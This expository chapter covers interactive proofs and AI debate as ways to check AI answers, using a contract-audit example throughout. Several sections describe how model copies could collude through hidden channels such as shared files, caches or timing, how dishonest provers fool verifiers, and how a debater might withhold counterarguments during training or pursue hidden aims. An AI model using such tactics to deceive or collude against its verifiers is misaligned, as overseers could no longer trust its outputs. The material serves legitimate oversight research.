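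Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, extended the method to all of PSPACE, the problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory. Mittmann (2006), in lecture slides also titled *IP = PSPACE*, dates the two discoveries to 13 and 26 December 1989.

Every problem in PSPACE can be written as a statement such as "there is an x such that for every y there is a z that makes this formula true". Deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game has this form. In arithmetic, "for every y" becomes the product of the polynomial's values at y = 0 and y = 1, and "there is an x" uses the rule for "or". Each of these steps can double the degree, so 20 steps could make it a million times larger, and the prover's messages would be too long to read. Shamir kept the degree low with extra variables. Shen's later, simpler method replaces x² with x wherever it appears, which leaves the polynomial's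 values at 0 and 1 unchanged because x² and x are equal there.

With a single prover, the verifier can't solve any problem outside PSPACE. A computer with polynomial memory can go through all possible conversations in turn and work out the best prover's chance of convincing the verifier, so it needs no prover to solve any problem the conversation could settle.

The honest prover in these protocols may need exponential time, which is infeasible for any AI model. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum reduced this time for computations whose steps can mostly run in parallel. In their protocol, which Chen and colleagues use as a building block, the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input.

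### The question a person cannot answer

The audit example looks like an ideal case for sum-check. It has 1,024 = 2¹⁰ contracts, so ten bits can number them. Let J be the expert's judgement, with J = 1 if a contract permits the sale and J = 0 if it doesn't. The report is right exactly when J sums to 1,024 over all ten-bit numbers. Sum-check would take ten rounds, and with 1,031 as the modulus, its soundness error would be at most 10/1,031, which is under 1%. The verifier would need one answer from the expert instead of 20, and would catch a single wrong judgement 99% of the time instead of 2%.

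The protocol fails at the last step, where the verifier has to evaluate J at ten random numbers between 0 and 1,030, perhaps (5, 7, 88, …). No contract corresponds to those numbers. Earlier, the verifier could compute f(5,7) because it could put any numbers into the formula xy + x. It has no formula for the expert's judgement, so it can only show the expert a contract and receive an answer.

A mathematician can still define the missing values. Suppose there are only two contracts, numbered 0 and 1. The straight line through the expert's two answers is

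J(0)(1 − x) + J(1)x,

and at x = 5 it gives −4J(0) + 5J(1). To compute this value, the verifier needs both of the expert's answers. With 1,024 contracts, the value at a random point is a weighted sum of all 1,024 answers, and about 98% of the time none of the weights is zero. The verifier would have to put every contract to the expert, which is the work it wanted to avoid. Asking the prover for the value is no use either, because this is the one number in the protocol that the verifier must obtain independently.

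This is why IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Before the theorem was proved, Fortnow and Sipser had constructed an oracle with which no interactive proof can show, for every formula without a solution, that it has none. Lund and colleagues remark that theirs was, to their knowledge, the first result to go against a published oracle. The two results don't conflict, because the proof needs the verifier to put new numbers into a formula, which it can't do with an oracle.

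The theorem can fail even without a contrived oracle. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) proved that IP and PSPACE differ for almost all oracles, meaning that if coin tosses decided every answer the oracle gives, the two classes would differ with probability 1.

### A rule of thumb for AI safety

Irving and Marshall, of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, concluded in 2025 that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety, because a verifier can put questions to people but has no formula for their judgement. Chen and colleagues say this requirement drove research towards debate, in which two opposed provers let a verifier decide every problem in PSPACE, whatever the oracle.

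Irving and Marshall offer this as a heuristic, and they don't define exactly what counts as a result that doesn't relativise. They allow that somebody may find a useful application that breaks the rule, which would be welcome, since techniques that don't relativise are often more powerful. A protocol can also meet the requirement and still not be useful. An oracle that everyone can query represents human intuition and its limits, but it leaves out the limits of the AI models' own intuitions.

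Human judgements, unlike a random oracle's answers, have patterns. An expert who has read fifty supplier contracts can often guess what the next one will say. The theorem about almost all oracles therefore doesn't prove that sum-check must fail for human judgement. The more direct objection is that nobody has a formula for human judgement that the verifier could trust.

### Models that prove their answers

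The heuristic doesn't apply when a verifier stronger than a person is available. For some tasks, a programmer can write out the checking procedure in full, and the older techniques still work. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) studies language models trained for such tasks. A self-proving model gives an answer and then proves to a fixed, hand-written verifier that the answer is right. The verifier is sound even against a prover that knows its code.

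The model's verifiability is the probability that it proves its answer to an input drawn at random from the expected range of inputs. If its verifiability is β and the verifier's soundness error is s, at least a fraction β − s of its answers must be correct. High correctness does not guarantee high verifiability, because a model can be right without being able to prove it.

The experiment used a small language model with 6.3 million parameters to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. The proof is two more integers. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6 and the proof can be −1 and 3, because −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The verifier checks this equation and checks that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must divide the left-hand side, and therefore 6, so no common divisor can be larger. A wrong answer can never pass, so the soundness error is exactly zero.

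The model was right 99.8% of the time when trained only to give answers. After Amit and colleagues trained it on examples of accepted proofs, it was still right 98.8% of the time but could prove only 60.3% of its answers. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model when the verifier accepted its proof raised this to 78.3%, but took millions of training steps. Adding intermediate steps of the calculation to the training examples worked best, with 96.0% of answers proved after 100,000 training steps.

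Training against a sound verifier avoids the reward hacking described in the previous section. The verifier for common divisors accepts no wrong answers, so a higher acceptance rate can only mean more correct answers with proofs. The drawback is low completeness. A user who relied on the model with 60.3% verifiability would have rejected nearly four answers in ten, almost all of them correct.

Zhang and colleagues point out another difference from most machine learning work with provers and verifiers, which uses the verifier mainly for training. A self-proving model's verifier also checks each answer when somebody uses the model, so the user doesn't have to rely on an average measured earlier. The experiment didn't test interaction, because its verifier asks no questions and only reads the two integers, as in an ordinary written proof.

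The method needs a separate verifier for each task and, in the form Amit and colleagues tested, a separately trained model. A person has to write the verifier and prove it is sound. This is possible for common divisors and for mathematics in a formal language such as Lean, whose proof checker follows fixed rules. But nobody can write one that checks whether a contract permits a sale.

### When every answer matters

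The failure of sum-check does not rule out other protocols that check the contracts with one prover and few questions to the expert. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) rules them out for computations in general. In the random oracle model (ROM), every party can query an oracle that gives random answers. If a computation takes t steps and may query this oracle at each step, then in the worst case the verifier needs a number of queries proportional to t, however long it interacts with the prover. This is about as many as it would need to run the whole computation without a prover.

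The proof uses parity. Imagine 1,024 random yes/no answers and a claim about their parity, meaning whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even. Changing any one answer changes the parity, so nobody can know it without being sure of all 1,024.

Suppose the true number is odd and a dishonest prover wants the verifier to accept "even". The prover picks one of the 1,024 answers at random and pretends it is the opposite, which would make the number even. It then follows the honest strategy for this imaginary case, so every reply it sends is exactly what an honest prover would have sent if that answer had been different.

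The verifier can detect the deception only by querying the oracle about the altered answer. Its 20 queries miss that answer with probability 1 − 20/1,024, or 98%. When they miss it, everything the verifier sees is consistent with a true claim and an honest prover. A verifier that always accepts true claims from an honest prover therefore accepts this false one at least 98% of the time. If it accepts true claims only two thirds of the time, the minimum that completeness allows, it still accepts the false one at least 65% of the time. To reduce the chance of accepting the false claim to the permitted one third, the verifier that always accepts true claims would need 683 queries, as many as with random sampling, and the one that accepts them two thirds of the time would need 512.

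More conversation doesn't help, because the dishonest prover can always reply as an honest prover would. Cryptography doesn't help either, because this prover doesn't need to solve a hard problem. It only has to look up the 1,024 answers, change one and follow the honest strategy, which takes hardly more work than being honest.

Barbara and colleagues use parity because changing any one answer changes the parity, whatever the other answers are. A rule that requires every answer to be "yes" would not suit their proof. If the answers are random, all 1,024 are "yes" with probability 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, so a verifier could reject the claim without checking and almost always be right.

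The contracts in the audit example are not random, but changing a single one can still make a correct report false. Suppose every contract in one file permits the sale, and a second file is the same except that one contract, in a random position, blocks it. A dishonest prover can treat the blocking contract as if it permitted the sale and otherwise behave exactly as it would for the first file. If the verifier always accepts a correct, honestly defended report, it accepts this false one at least 98% of the time.

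A verifier can achieve that figure by opening 20 contracts at random, without asking the prover anything. The figure is therefore the best possible with one prover and 20 queries, for a verifier that never rejects an honest, correct report. The verifier can't use algebra to expose the false judgement, because the only evidence against it is the expert's answer about that one contract.

This argument assumes that the verifier has no information about a contract until the expert has judged it. In slides on their result, Barbara and colleagues note that an oracle with enough structure is easier to deal with, because the verifier can learn to predict its answers and then use ordinary proofs on the prediction. For contracts, this would mean training a model to imitate the expert and defining a correct judgement as whatever the model outputs. The proof would then be sound with respect to the model's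 judgements. If the model always misread the clause in the bad contract, the verifier would accept the false report with a valid proof, so it would again depend on a single judge with blind spots.

Chen and colleagues construct single-prover protocols for computations whose output stays correct when a small share of the answers are wrong. The audit isn't one of these computations. The number of the bad contract is enough to refute its false report, and the expert could confirm it in five minutes, but a lone dishonest prover who knows that number has no reason to reveal it.

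## Two provers who cannot talk to each other

A lone prover can fit each answer to the questions it has already heard. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988), in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, restricted this freedom by adding a second prover. The two provers can agree on any strategy beforehand, but once the questioning starts, neither can message the other or see the other's questions. Ben-Or and colleagues compare them to two suspects who prepare a joint alibi and then answer an interrogator's random questions in separate rooms.

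Soundness has to hold against every pair of provers who can't communicate, even if both are dishonest and have the same aim. The model was originally designed for cryptography. Earlier proofs that revealed nothing except the truth of a claim had relied on the unproven assumption that certain problems are hard to solve, and Ben-Or and colleagues replaced that assumption with the requirement that the provers be kept separate. They also showed that using more than two provers adds no power, and that every two-prover protocol has a counterpart in which honest provers always convince the verifier of a true claim.

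### The clause-variable game

Take a logical formula made of clauses, each of which joins three variables with "or", such as "x or y or not z". The provers claim that some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Aaronson, Impagliazzo and Moshkovitz (2014), in *AM with Multiple Merlins*, describe a standard way to test such a claim:

1. The verifier picks a clause at random and asks one prover, the clause prover, for the values of its three variables.
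2. The verifier picks one of those three variables at random and asks the other prover, the variable prover, for its value, without naming the clause.
3. The verifier accepts if the clause prover's values make the clause true and both provers give the same value for the shared variable.

If the claim is true, the provers agree beforehand on one assignment that works, and they always pass.

Now suppose the claim is false, and every assignment leaves at least a fraction δ of the clauses false. The variable prover hears only the name of a variable, so its strategy is an assignment, with one fixed value for each variable. With probability at least δ, the verifier picks a clause that this assignment makes false. If the clause prover answers with the assignment's values, the verifier rejects because the clause is false. If it changes any of the three values, the verifier asks about a changed variable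 with probability at least 1/3 and rejects because the provers' answers differ. The verifier therefore accepts with probability at most 1 − δ/3.

The smallest example has three variables and eight clauses, one for each way of negating some, all or none of them. Every assignment makes exactly one clause false, so δ = 1/8 and the verifier accepts with probability at most 23/24, or about 96%. Two dishonest provers can reach this bound by answering "true" for every variable, except that the clause prover calls one variable false when it receives "not x or not y or not z". The verifier picks that clause one time in eight, and then asks about the altered variable one time in three.

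One round is far too weak a test, but the provers' chance of passing each new round is at most 23/24, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Their chance of passing 109 rounds in a row is therefore below 1%. Over those rounds, the verifier only has to ask 218 short questions, look up clauses, and compare the answers.

The number of rounds depends heavily on δ. If only one clause in 1,024 is false, the verifier needs about 14,000 rounds for the same assurance. Aaronson and colleagues avoid this problem with the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which rewrites any formula as a somewhat longer one. If some assignment satisfies the original formula, some assignment also satisfies the new one. Otherwise, every assignment leaves at least a fixed share of the new clauses false.

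Sending all the questions at once reduces error less than playing one round after another. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser assumed the two methods were equivalent in an earlier version of *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, then found a counterexample. In this small game, provers can win a single copy at most half the time, but they can win two simultaneous copies with probability 3/8 instead of 1/4, because each prover sees both of its questions before answering either. A later theorem shows that the error still falls exponentially with the number of simultaneous copies, though more slowly.

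### Why one prover always passes

The game is useless against a single prover who hears both questions. Every clause can be satisfied on its own, so the prover gives values that satisfy the one it is asked about, then repeats the matching value when the verifier asks about a variable. Asking about the variable first doesn't help, because the prover can still choose the other two values to make the clause true. A single prover therefore passes every round, even with the eight-clause formula that no assignment satisfies.

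The variable prover must answer without knowing the clause, so its answers are fixed in advance. A sealed list of values would serve the same purpose somewhat better, because a verifier that could read three entries would see a clause's values directly and catch a false claim with probability δ instead of δ/3.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, give a general formula for this loss. Suppose a verifier that reads q answers from a fixed source has soundness error ε. If it instead puts all q questions to one prover and repeats one of them, chosen at random, to the other, the soundness error is at most

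1 − (1 − ε)/q.

With q = 3 and ε = 1 − δ, this gives the 1 − δ/3 of the clause-variable game.

The two questions also have to be related. If the verifier chose the clause and the variable independently, the variable would rarely appear in the clause, so the verifier would usually have nothing to compare. One remedy is to ask one prover about many clauses and the other about many variables, so that some overlap by chance. With n variables, lists of length roughly √n are enough. But Aaronson and colleagues prove that independent questions cannot give more than a polynomial saving over a single prover who answers one random challenge.

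### Checking a certificate too long to write down

For a formula with a thousand variables, the provers could simply write the assignment down. Separating them helps when the assignment is too long for anyone to write or read. In *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that the problems with multi-prover interactive proofs are exactly those in NEXP, the class in which a "yes" may need an exponentially long certificate. The theorem is written MIP = NEXP, where MIP is the class of problems with such proofs.

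One half of the theorem is fairly easy, and Fortnow and colleagues had already proved it. The provers' joint strategy is a table with an answer for every question they might receive. A computer with exponential time can check such a table against every possible sequence of the verifier's coin tosses, so the table can serve as the certificate.

For the harder half, Babai and colleagues rewrite the certificate as an assignment to a formula with exponentially many variables and clauses. Nobody can write this formula out, but a short rule produces any clause on request. Picking clauses at random would fail, because a false claim may leave only one of them false. The proof instead checks all the clauses together:

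- The verifier turns "every clause is true" into a sum of squares that is 0 only if no clause is false, and runs sum-check on it, the protocol from the previous section.
- The last step of sum-check needs the assignment's values at random numbers other than 0 and 1. The provers supply them by extending the assignment to a multilinear function, which follows a straight line whenever only one of its inputs changes.
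- Dishonest provers might use some other function, so the verifier picks random lines along which one input changes and tests whether several values on each line fit a straight line. A function that passes this test is very likely to agree with a multilinear one almost everywhere.
- The verifier repeats one of its questions about the function, chosen at random, to the other prover. Many repetitions of the whole procedure make the chance of undetected cheating very small.

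The result means that two provers can establish strictly more than a written proof can, since NEXP is known to be larger than NP. Babai and colleagues attribute the apparent gain from PSPACE with one prover to NEXP with two solely to the answers being fixed in advance.

The honest provers may need exponential time, as in the protocols for PSPACE, so practical use depends on finding a narrower task for which their computation is feasible.

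### A protocol for refutations

A SAT solver searches for an assignment that satisfies a formula. If it finds one, anyone can check it quickly. If it reports that none exists, it can support that claim with a resolution refutation, a list of clauses that starts with the formula's own. Each new clause follows from two earlier ones, as "y" follows from "x or y" and "not x or y". The list ends with the empty clause, which is a contradiction. Each step is simple to check, but the refutation can be exponentially longer than the formula.

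*A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss et al., November 2026) presents a way to check a refutation without reading it. The prover encodes the refutation as three multilinear polynomials. One lists the clauses, and the other two give the positions of the two earlier clauses from which each new clause follows. The verifier uses the original formula to build an arithmetic expression that is zero everywhere only if these polynomials describe a valid refutation. In a valid refutation, the list begins with the formula's clauses and reaches the empty clause, and each new clause follows from the two cited for it, which must come earlier in the list to rule out circular reasoning.

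The verifier then picks a random point and checks whether the expression is zero there. It works through the expression piece by piece, much as in sum-check, until it needs only one value from each of the three polynomials. It gets these three values from a prover whose answers must not depend on earlier questions. The verifier needs the second prover for a separate test, which checks that the polynomials are multilinear. The number of questions in this test grows in proportion to the number of variables.

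Czerner and colleagues tried the protocol on 2,890 formulas, nearly all from standard collections, with up to 250 variables. On the larger formulas, their verifier was about 1,000 times faster than a conventional checker that reads the whole refutation, and the prover's messages were about 1,000 times shorter than the refutation. But the prover took about 150 times as long as the solver had needed to find the refutation, and 16 formulas exceeded the one-hour limit.

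These measurements don't test isolation, because the program trusts the solver enough that one prover suffices. It leaves out the multilinearity test and trusts the solver to produce three polynomials of the right form, though not to produce a correct refutation. Czerner and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that programming languages routinely check whether data have the right form, so a user who can read the solver's code may reasonably rely on these checks.

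They acknowledge that the full protocol requires trust, because a verifier cannot check that two provers are independent or that a prover has no memory. In their view, multi-prover protocols can therefore provide "safety" but not "security". In the usual sense of these words, the protocol protects against a faulty solver but not against an adversary determined to get around the separation.

### Copies of one model as provers

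Using two copies of the same AI model as provers does not break soundness, even if both want to deceive the verifier and each can work out what the other would say to any question. The theorem already allows the provers to agree on any strategy beforehand, and having identical weights is a thorough form of such agreement. The variable prover may know exactly how its copy would answer every clause, but it still doesn't know which clause the verifier picked.

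A hidden channel is far more damaging. In the clause-variable game, one bit per round lets the two copies pass every round, whatever the formula. The copies agree beforehand on two assignments, one with every variable true and one with every variable false. At least one of them satisfies any given clause, because a clause that is false when all its variables are true contains only negated variables, so it is true when they are all false. The clause prover answers from an assignment that satisfies its clause and uses the bit to signal which one it chose. The variable prover then answers from the same assignment, so the two answers agree.

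Such a bit could travel through a shared file, a cache of earlier answers or a tool that both copies can use. It could also travel through timing if one copy can tell how long the other took to reply. Babai and colleagues deal with timing by fixing the order and time of every message in advance. The verifier can replace the second prover by restoring one model to a saved state before each question, but Guan and colleagues warn that soundness fails if the model can use outside storage that the verifier doesn't also restore.

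Babai and colleagues note that the provers may talk between rounds, because the limit on their success in the next round holds whatever they have said before. So the verifier can use the same two copies in every round, as long as neither learns anything about the other's question until both have answered.

Czerner and colleagues' objection applies fully when the provers run on somebody else's computers, because their answers would not reveal a channel between them. A company that runs both copies on its own machines can make communication harder by cutting network access, clearing the memory and restricting the tools. But the soundness error is still at least the chance that these measures have a gap the models can exploit, and more rounds do not reduce that chance.

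Isolation can also reduce completeness, because honest copies may disagree. A formula can have many satisfying assignments, and two copies that haven't agreed on one will contradict each other. Even with an agreed assignment, a language model sometimes makes mistakes. If two honest copies fail 1% of rounds, they pass all 109 only a third of the time. The verifier would have to run more rounds and tolerate some failures. This is possible here because a dishonest pair fails at least 4.2% of rounds on the eight-clause formula. Debate protocols that involve cross-examining copies of an opponent have a similar problem.

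### The same lie about one contract

In the audit example, two provers can fix the step where sum-check failed. The verifier needed the expert's judgement at numbers that don't correspond to any contract. The provers can supply these values, just as they supply the missing values of an assignment. The multilinearity test and the repeated question check that the values come from a single list of 1,024 answers, and sum-check then confirms that every answer on the list is "yes".

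But nobody doubted that the report gave 1,024 "yes" answers. The verifier wants to know whether those answers match the expert's judgements. Suppose contract 613 blocks the sale, but both provers say that it permits the sale. Their answers agree and pass every consistency test. With the formula, the verifier could use a short rule to work out what each clause required. It has no such rule for working out what the expert would say about contract 613, so it can only find out by asking the expert.

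Fortnow and colleagues prove that no better set of questions avoids this problem. They consider the claim that an oracle answers "yes" to every string of n bits. When n = 10, there are 1,024 strings, and this is the claim in the audit. They construct an oracle for which claims of this form have no multi-prover interactive proof.

With 20 checks, the limit is the same 98% false acceptance as for a single prover. The verifier can notice one wrong judgement only by showing the expert the contract in question, so questioning more isolated provers would not improve on this limit.

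Like IP = PSPACE, MIP = NEXP therefore does not relativise. Chang and colleagues extended their result about random oracles to multi-prover proofs, showing that for almost all oracles, not just one contrived example, there are claims of the form "every answer is yes" that isolated provers cannot establish.

This can happen even if the provers don't intend to deceive. Like many of the pooled judges, two copies of one model share blind spots, and keeping the copies from communicating doesn't remove them.

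## Two opposed provers, and cross-examination

In the audit example, the verifier can refute the false report with one check if it knows which contract to open. Two isolated provers have no reason to name that contract, because both want the verifier to accept. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives one of them a reason by having two AI models argue before a human judge, where only one can win. The game is zero-sum, so anything that improves one model's chance of winning reduces the other's by the same amount.

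### Following a lie down the tree

Suppose one model, the proponent, defends the report that all 1,024 contracts permit the sale. A second model, the opponent, wins if the verifier rejects the report. Only contract 613 blocks the sale.

The contracts can be arranged as a binary tree. The full set splits into two halves of 512, each half into two quarters of 256, and after ten splits every branch holds a single contract. The report is true only if its claims about both halves are true, so the opponent says which half contains an error, here contracts 513 to 1,024. It then picks 513 to 768, and after ten choices in total only contract 613 is left. The expert reads it and finds that it blocks the sale, and the verifier rejects the report.

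If the report is correct, the expert will answer "yes" whichever contract the opponent leads the verifier to. A correct report therefore always passes, and a false one always fails if the opponent plays well. The verifier needs five minutes of the expert's time instead of 85 hours.

For this report, the opponent could skip the tree and just say "613". The tree is necessary when no single item reveals the error. Suppose the report puts the number of contracts that need the supplier's consent at 37, but the true number is 38. The proponent must state a number for each half of the contracts, and the verifier checks that the two add up to 37. Since the true numbers add up to 38, at least one of the stated numbers is wrong, and the opponent picks it. The proponent then splits that number in the same way. After ten rounds, the proponent has made a false claim about a single contract, and the expert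 can check that claim. Irving and colleagues use this method to count the prime numbers up to a large limit. The verifier only has to do some additions and test whether one number is prime.

Debate also works for parity, where a single prover saved the verifier almost no work. The proponent states whether the number of "yes" answers in each half is odd or even, and the verifier needs only one query to decide the debate.

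For this to work, the judge must rule against a debater that makes even one false claim, however good its other claims are. Irving and colleagues worry that human judges may find this unnatural. A judge who is moved by one of a debater's arguments may still side with that debater after a weaker argument turns out to be misleading.

### Why debate reaches PSPACE

To measure how much debate can settle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time procedure. Alone, such a procedure can solve only the problems in the class P. If a prover can show it a certificate, it can handle problems in NP. If an opponent can reply, it can handle claims of the form "there is an x such that for every y this formula is true". Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". With a polynomial number of statements, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE.

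The proof is short, because every problem in PSPACE can be written as such an alternating statement. The debaters go through the variables in order, with the proponent choosing a value for each "there is" variable and the opponent choosing one for each "for every" variable. The verifier then puts these values into the formula and accepts if it is true.

The proponent can win on the true statement "there is an x such that for every y, x or y is true" by making x true. On the false statement "there is an x such that for every y, x equals y", the opponent can win by giving y the opposite value to x. The same holds for longer statements. If the statement is true, the proponent always has a choice that keeps it true, whatever the opponent picks next. If it is false, no choice of x works for every y, so the opponent can answer each x with a y that keeps it false. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰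 possible games, but the verifier watches one game and evaluates the formula once.

Debate, like questioning a single prover, can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory can play out every possible game. The theorem is therefore an equality, DEBATE = PSPACE.

This proof still works when the formula contains questions to an expert, as the audit report does: "for every ten-bit number y, the expert says that contract y permits the sale". The players in a debate choose only 0 or 1, so ten choices always give the number of a real contract, whereas the verifier in sum-check needed the expert's judgement at numbers like 5 and 88, which matched no contract. Russell and Sundaram (1993) state the equality for every oracle in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*, which appeared 25 years before anyone proposed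 debate for AI safety.

The verifier in this proof needs no randomness, unlike a verifier that questions a single prover. Predictable questions do no harm in a debate because they come from an opponent that is looking for the flaw.

### What a debate costs

The theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. An honest debater might have to search through every possible solution to a problem before it could win, which no real model can do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore designed protocols for doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest side does little more work than solving the problem would take, and the verifier does far less. Soundness now depends on an honest opponent, which must keep the probability that the verifier accepts a false claim below 1/2. For completeness, an honest proponent must get a true claim accepted with probability above 1/2. Both conditions must hold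 whatever the dishonest side does, even if it has unlimited computing power.

Consider a computation that takes T steps, uses an amount S of memory, and asks the oracle questions of length l. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two theorems about it for an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question. Up to constant factors:

- There is a debate in which the honest debaters need time T log T, the verifier needs time S log T, and the verifier queries the oracle a constant number of times.
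- If the verifier may read selected parts of the debate instead of all of it, the verifier's time falls to l log T, with the other costs unchanged.

Neither protocol gives a wrong verdict when the honest side follows its strategy. In the first, the proponent describes the state of the computation at its midpoint, the opponent says which half contains an error, and they repeat this on that half until a single step remains. A computation of a million steps takes 20 rounds. In the second, the proponent writes down every step, the opponent names one that is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step.

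An honest opponent can do its part by running the computation itself and comparing the results. In the audit, the opponent goes through all the contracts again and reports any difference. This roughly doubles the AI models' work, but the expert only has to check one contract.

The theorems also cover cases where the proponent has to come up with the solution itself, such as a plan with a long argument for it. But they apply only if a person with enough time could check the argument by reading all of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to handle reasoning that no person could check, however much time they had.

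A more recent result counts everything the verifier reads. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define the debate query complexity of a yes/no function as the smallest number of bits that a verifier must read, from the input and the debate together, to reach the right verdict. They prove that

PSPACE/poly = the functions with debate query complexity O(log n),

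where n is the length of the input. The suffix "/poly" means that the verifier also gets some fixed advice of polynomial length, which may depend on n but not on the particular input.

One half of the proof starts from circuits, which compute a function through a network of simple gates such as "and" and "or". The proponent writes down the value of every gate, and the opponent points to a wrong one. If the circuit has s gates, the verifier reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits: log₂ s for the pointer, and three for the values of that gate and its two inputs. For harder problems, the debaters first hold an ordinary debate. The proponent then writes out the calculation by which the verifier would have judged it, and the opponent points to an error in that calculation.

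In the audit, the input is the expert's 1,024 answers. The opponent gives the number of a contract in ten bits, and the verifier reads those bits and the expert's one-bit answer for that contract, eleven bits in total. A verifier that tosses no coins cannot manage with fewer, because it must be able to reach any of the 1,024 answers, and with ten yes/no readings there are at most 1,023 positions it could read across all possible runs. Coin tosses would help very little, since the paper proves that even a randomised verifier needs at least log₂ n − 3 bits for a function that depends on its whole input. For an input of a million bits, about 20 readings are enough.

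It would be hard to prove that any practical problem needs many more bits than this. A proof that some problem in NP needs log₂ n + 6 bits would also prove that its circuits need at least 8n gates, and the best lower bound the paper cites for such problems is about 5n.

Some of these bits take much longer to get than others, since reading a contract number takes seconds and getting the expert's answer takes five minutes. The verifier also has to read the disputed question in full. Without an oracle, a verifier that tosses a few coins can settle every problem in PSPACE by reading a constant number of bits of the debate, but that theorem relies on algebra, as sum-check does. Russell and Sundaram prove that it fails for almost all oracles. With such an oracle, even a verifier that reads nᵏ bits, for any fixed k, cannot settle some problems in NP. Their proof uses questions of n²ᵏ bits, which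 are too long for the verifier to read.

### What the debaters have to be like

Soundness holds whatever the provers do when there is one prover or two isolated ones, but in a debate it depends on the opponent trying to expose errors. If both debaters want the verifier to accept the false report, the opponent can send the expert to contract 12, where there is no error, and the verifier accepts every time. That is slightly worse than opening 20 contracts at random, which catches the error 2% of the time. The verifier can instead check one contract chosen by the opponent and 19 chosen at random. This works just as well against an honest opponent, but it catches a colluding pair only 1.9% of the time.

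The zero-sum reward is supposed to prevent collusion. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but rejected the idea because the two could then agree on consistent lies. A zero-sum reward removes that incentive within the game, but it may not be enough if a model has goals outside the game. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to train a model. One danger is that a model avoids certain good counterarguments during training to keep people from learning of them, and training can't reinforce arguments the model never tries. Buhl and colleagues offer several ideas for detecting this, but say nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

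The debaters also need comparable ability, because a much stronger proponent could tell lies that the opponent can't refute. Using the same model on both sides largely ensures this, although speaking first or last may still be an advantage. Small weaknesses add up over a long debate. If the opponent picks the right half 90% of the time, it makes all ten choices correctly and reaches contract 613 only 35% of the time. To keep the soundness error at one third, it has to be right about 96% of the time at each step.

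Two perfectly matched debaters can still fail if neither can find the flaw in an argument. If both are copies of a model that misreads the clause in contract 613, the opponent sees nothing to object to. A dishonest proponent can also look for false arguments whose flaw neither side can locate. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments in *Debate update* (2020). One newer protocol deals with them by removing counterarguments altogether, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists whether counterarguments can be restored as an open problem.

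*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) explains how heavily the PSPACE theorem depends on optimal play. According to the post, a person who knows that the debaters play optimally can trust their answer to any problem in PSPACE, but may not be able to check it. Nobody expects real models to play optimally on the hardest problems in PSPACE. The theorem therefore shows that the judge's limits need not be the bottleneck, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular model will play that well.

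Finally, the judge must get the last small question right, which may be possible even in an unfamiliar subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in which one debater claims to have found the first mistake. The dispute narrows to a single inference about objects the judge has never heard of. If both debaters accept the premises, the judge may still see that the conclusion follows. The debater who claimed the mistake can't then switch to a different step, because it said this was the first one. But people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and Irving and colleagues regard whether human judges are good enough as an open empirical question. According to Buhl and colleagues, the gains measured so far come mostly from experiments in which the debaters could see information that the judge couldn't.

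*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can choose among winning arguments to serve a hidden purpose, so even a correct verdict does not establish what the debater's wider aims are.

### Questioning a copy

A judge who follows an argument without fully understanding its terms may not notice when one of them changes meaning. Barnes and Christiano saw this happen when people debated physics puzzles before judges who didn't know the answer. In one puzzle, a block of ice with an air bubble inside floats in water. The amount of water displaced by "the iceberg" depends on whether the phrase includes the air, and a dishonest debater could use whichever meaning suited each question.

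The same trick works with contracts. Suppose a parent company is up for sale, and one of its subsidiaries signed contract 613. The contract ends if the parent gets a new owner. The proponent argues that the contract permits the sale, in two steps:

1. The Company keeps its present owner.
2. If the Company keeps its present owner, the contract stays in force.

No single meaning of "the Company" makes both steps true. If it means the subsidiary, the first step is true, because the parent will still own the subsidiary after the sale, but the second is false, because the contract depends on who owns the parent. If it means the parent, the second step is true and the first is false.

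The proponent can still defend either step on its own. If the opponent attacks the first, the proponent replies that it meant the subsidiary, which isn't changing hands. If the opponent attacks the second, the proponent replies that it meant the parent, as the contract does. Since the debate follows only one branch, the verifier hears one of these replies and finds it correct.

Here the opponent could expose the trick by explaining both meanings, and a good judge would understand the explanation. In a long technical argument, dozens of terms may need definitions, and defining them all may take more text than the judge has time to read.

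Cross-examination solves this by letting a debater question copies of its opponent. Before attacking either step, the opponent asks a copy of the proponent, taken just after it made the argument, what "the Company" means. The copy doesn't know which step the opponent will attack, so it can't choose the meaning to fit. If it answers "the subsidiary", the opponent attacks the second step and shows the verifier this answer. If it answers "the parent", the opponent attacks the first step. Either way, the proponent must defend a false claim or contradict its own copy.

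The copy could answer at random, which might match what the proponent says later. The opponent can then question several copies. If each picks one of the two meanings with equal probability, the chance that ten copies all agree is 1 in 512, so the opponent will almost always get two contradictory answers to show the verifier.

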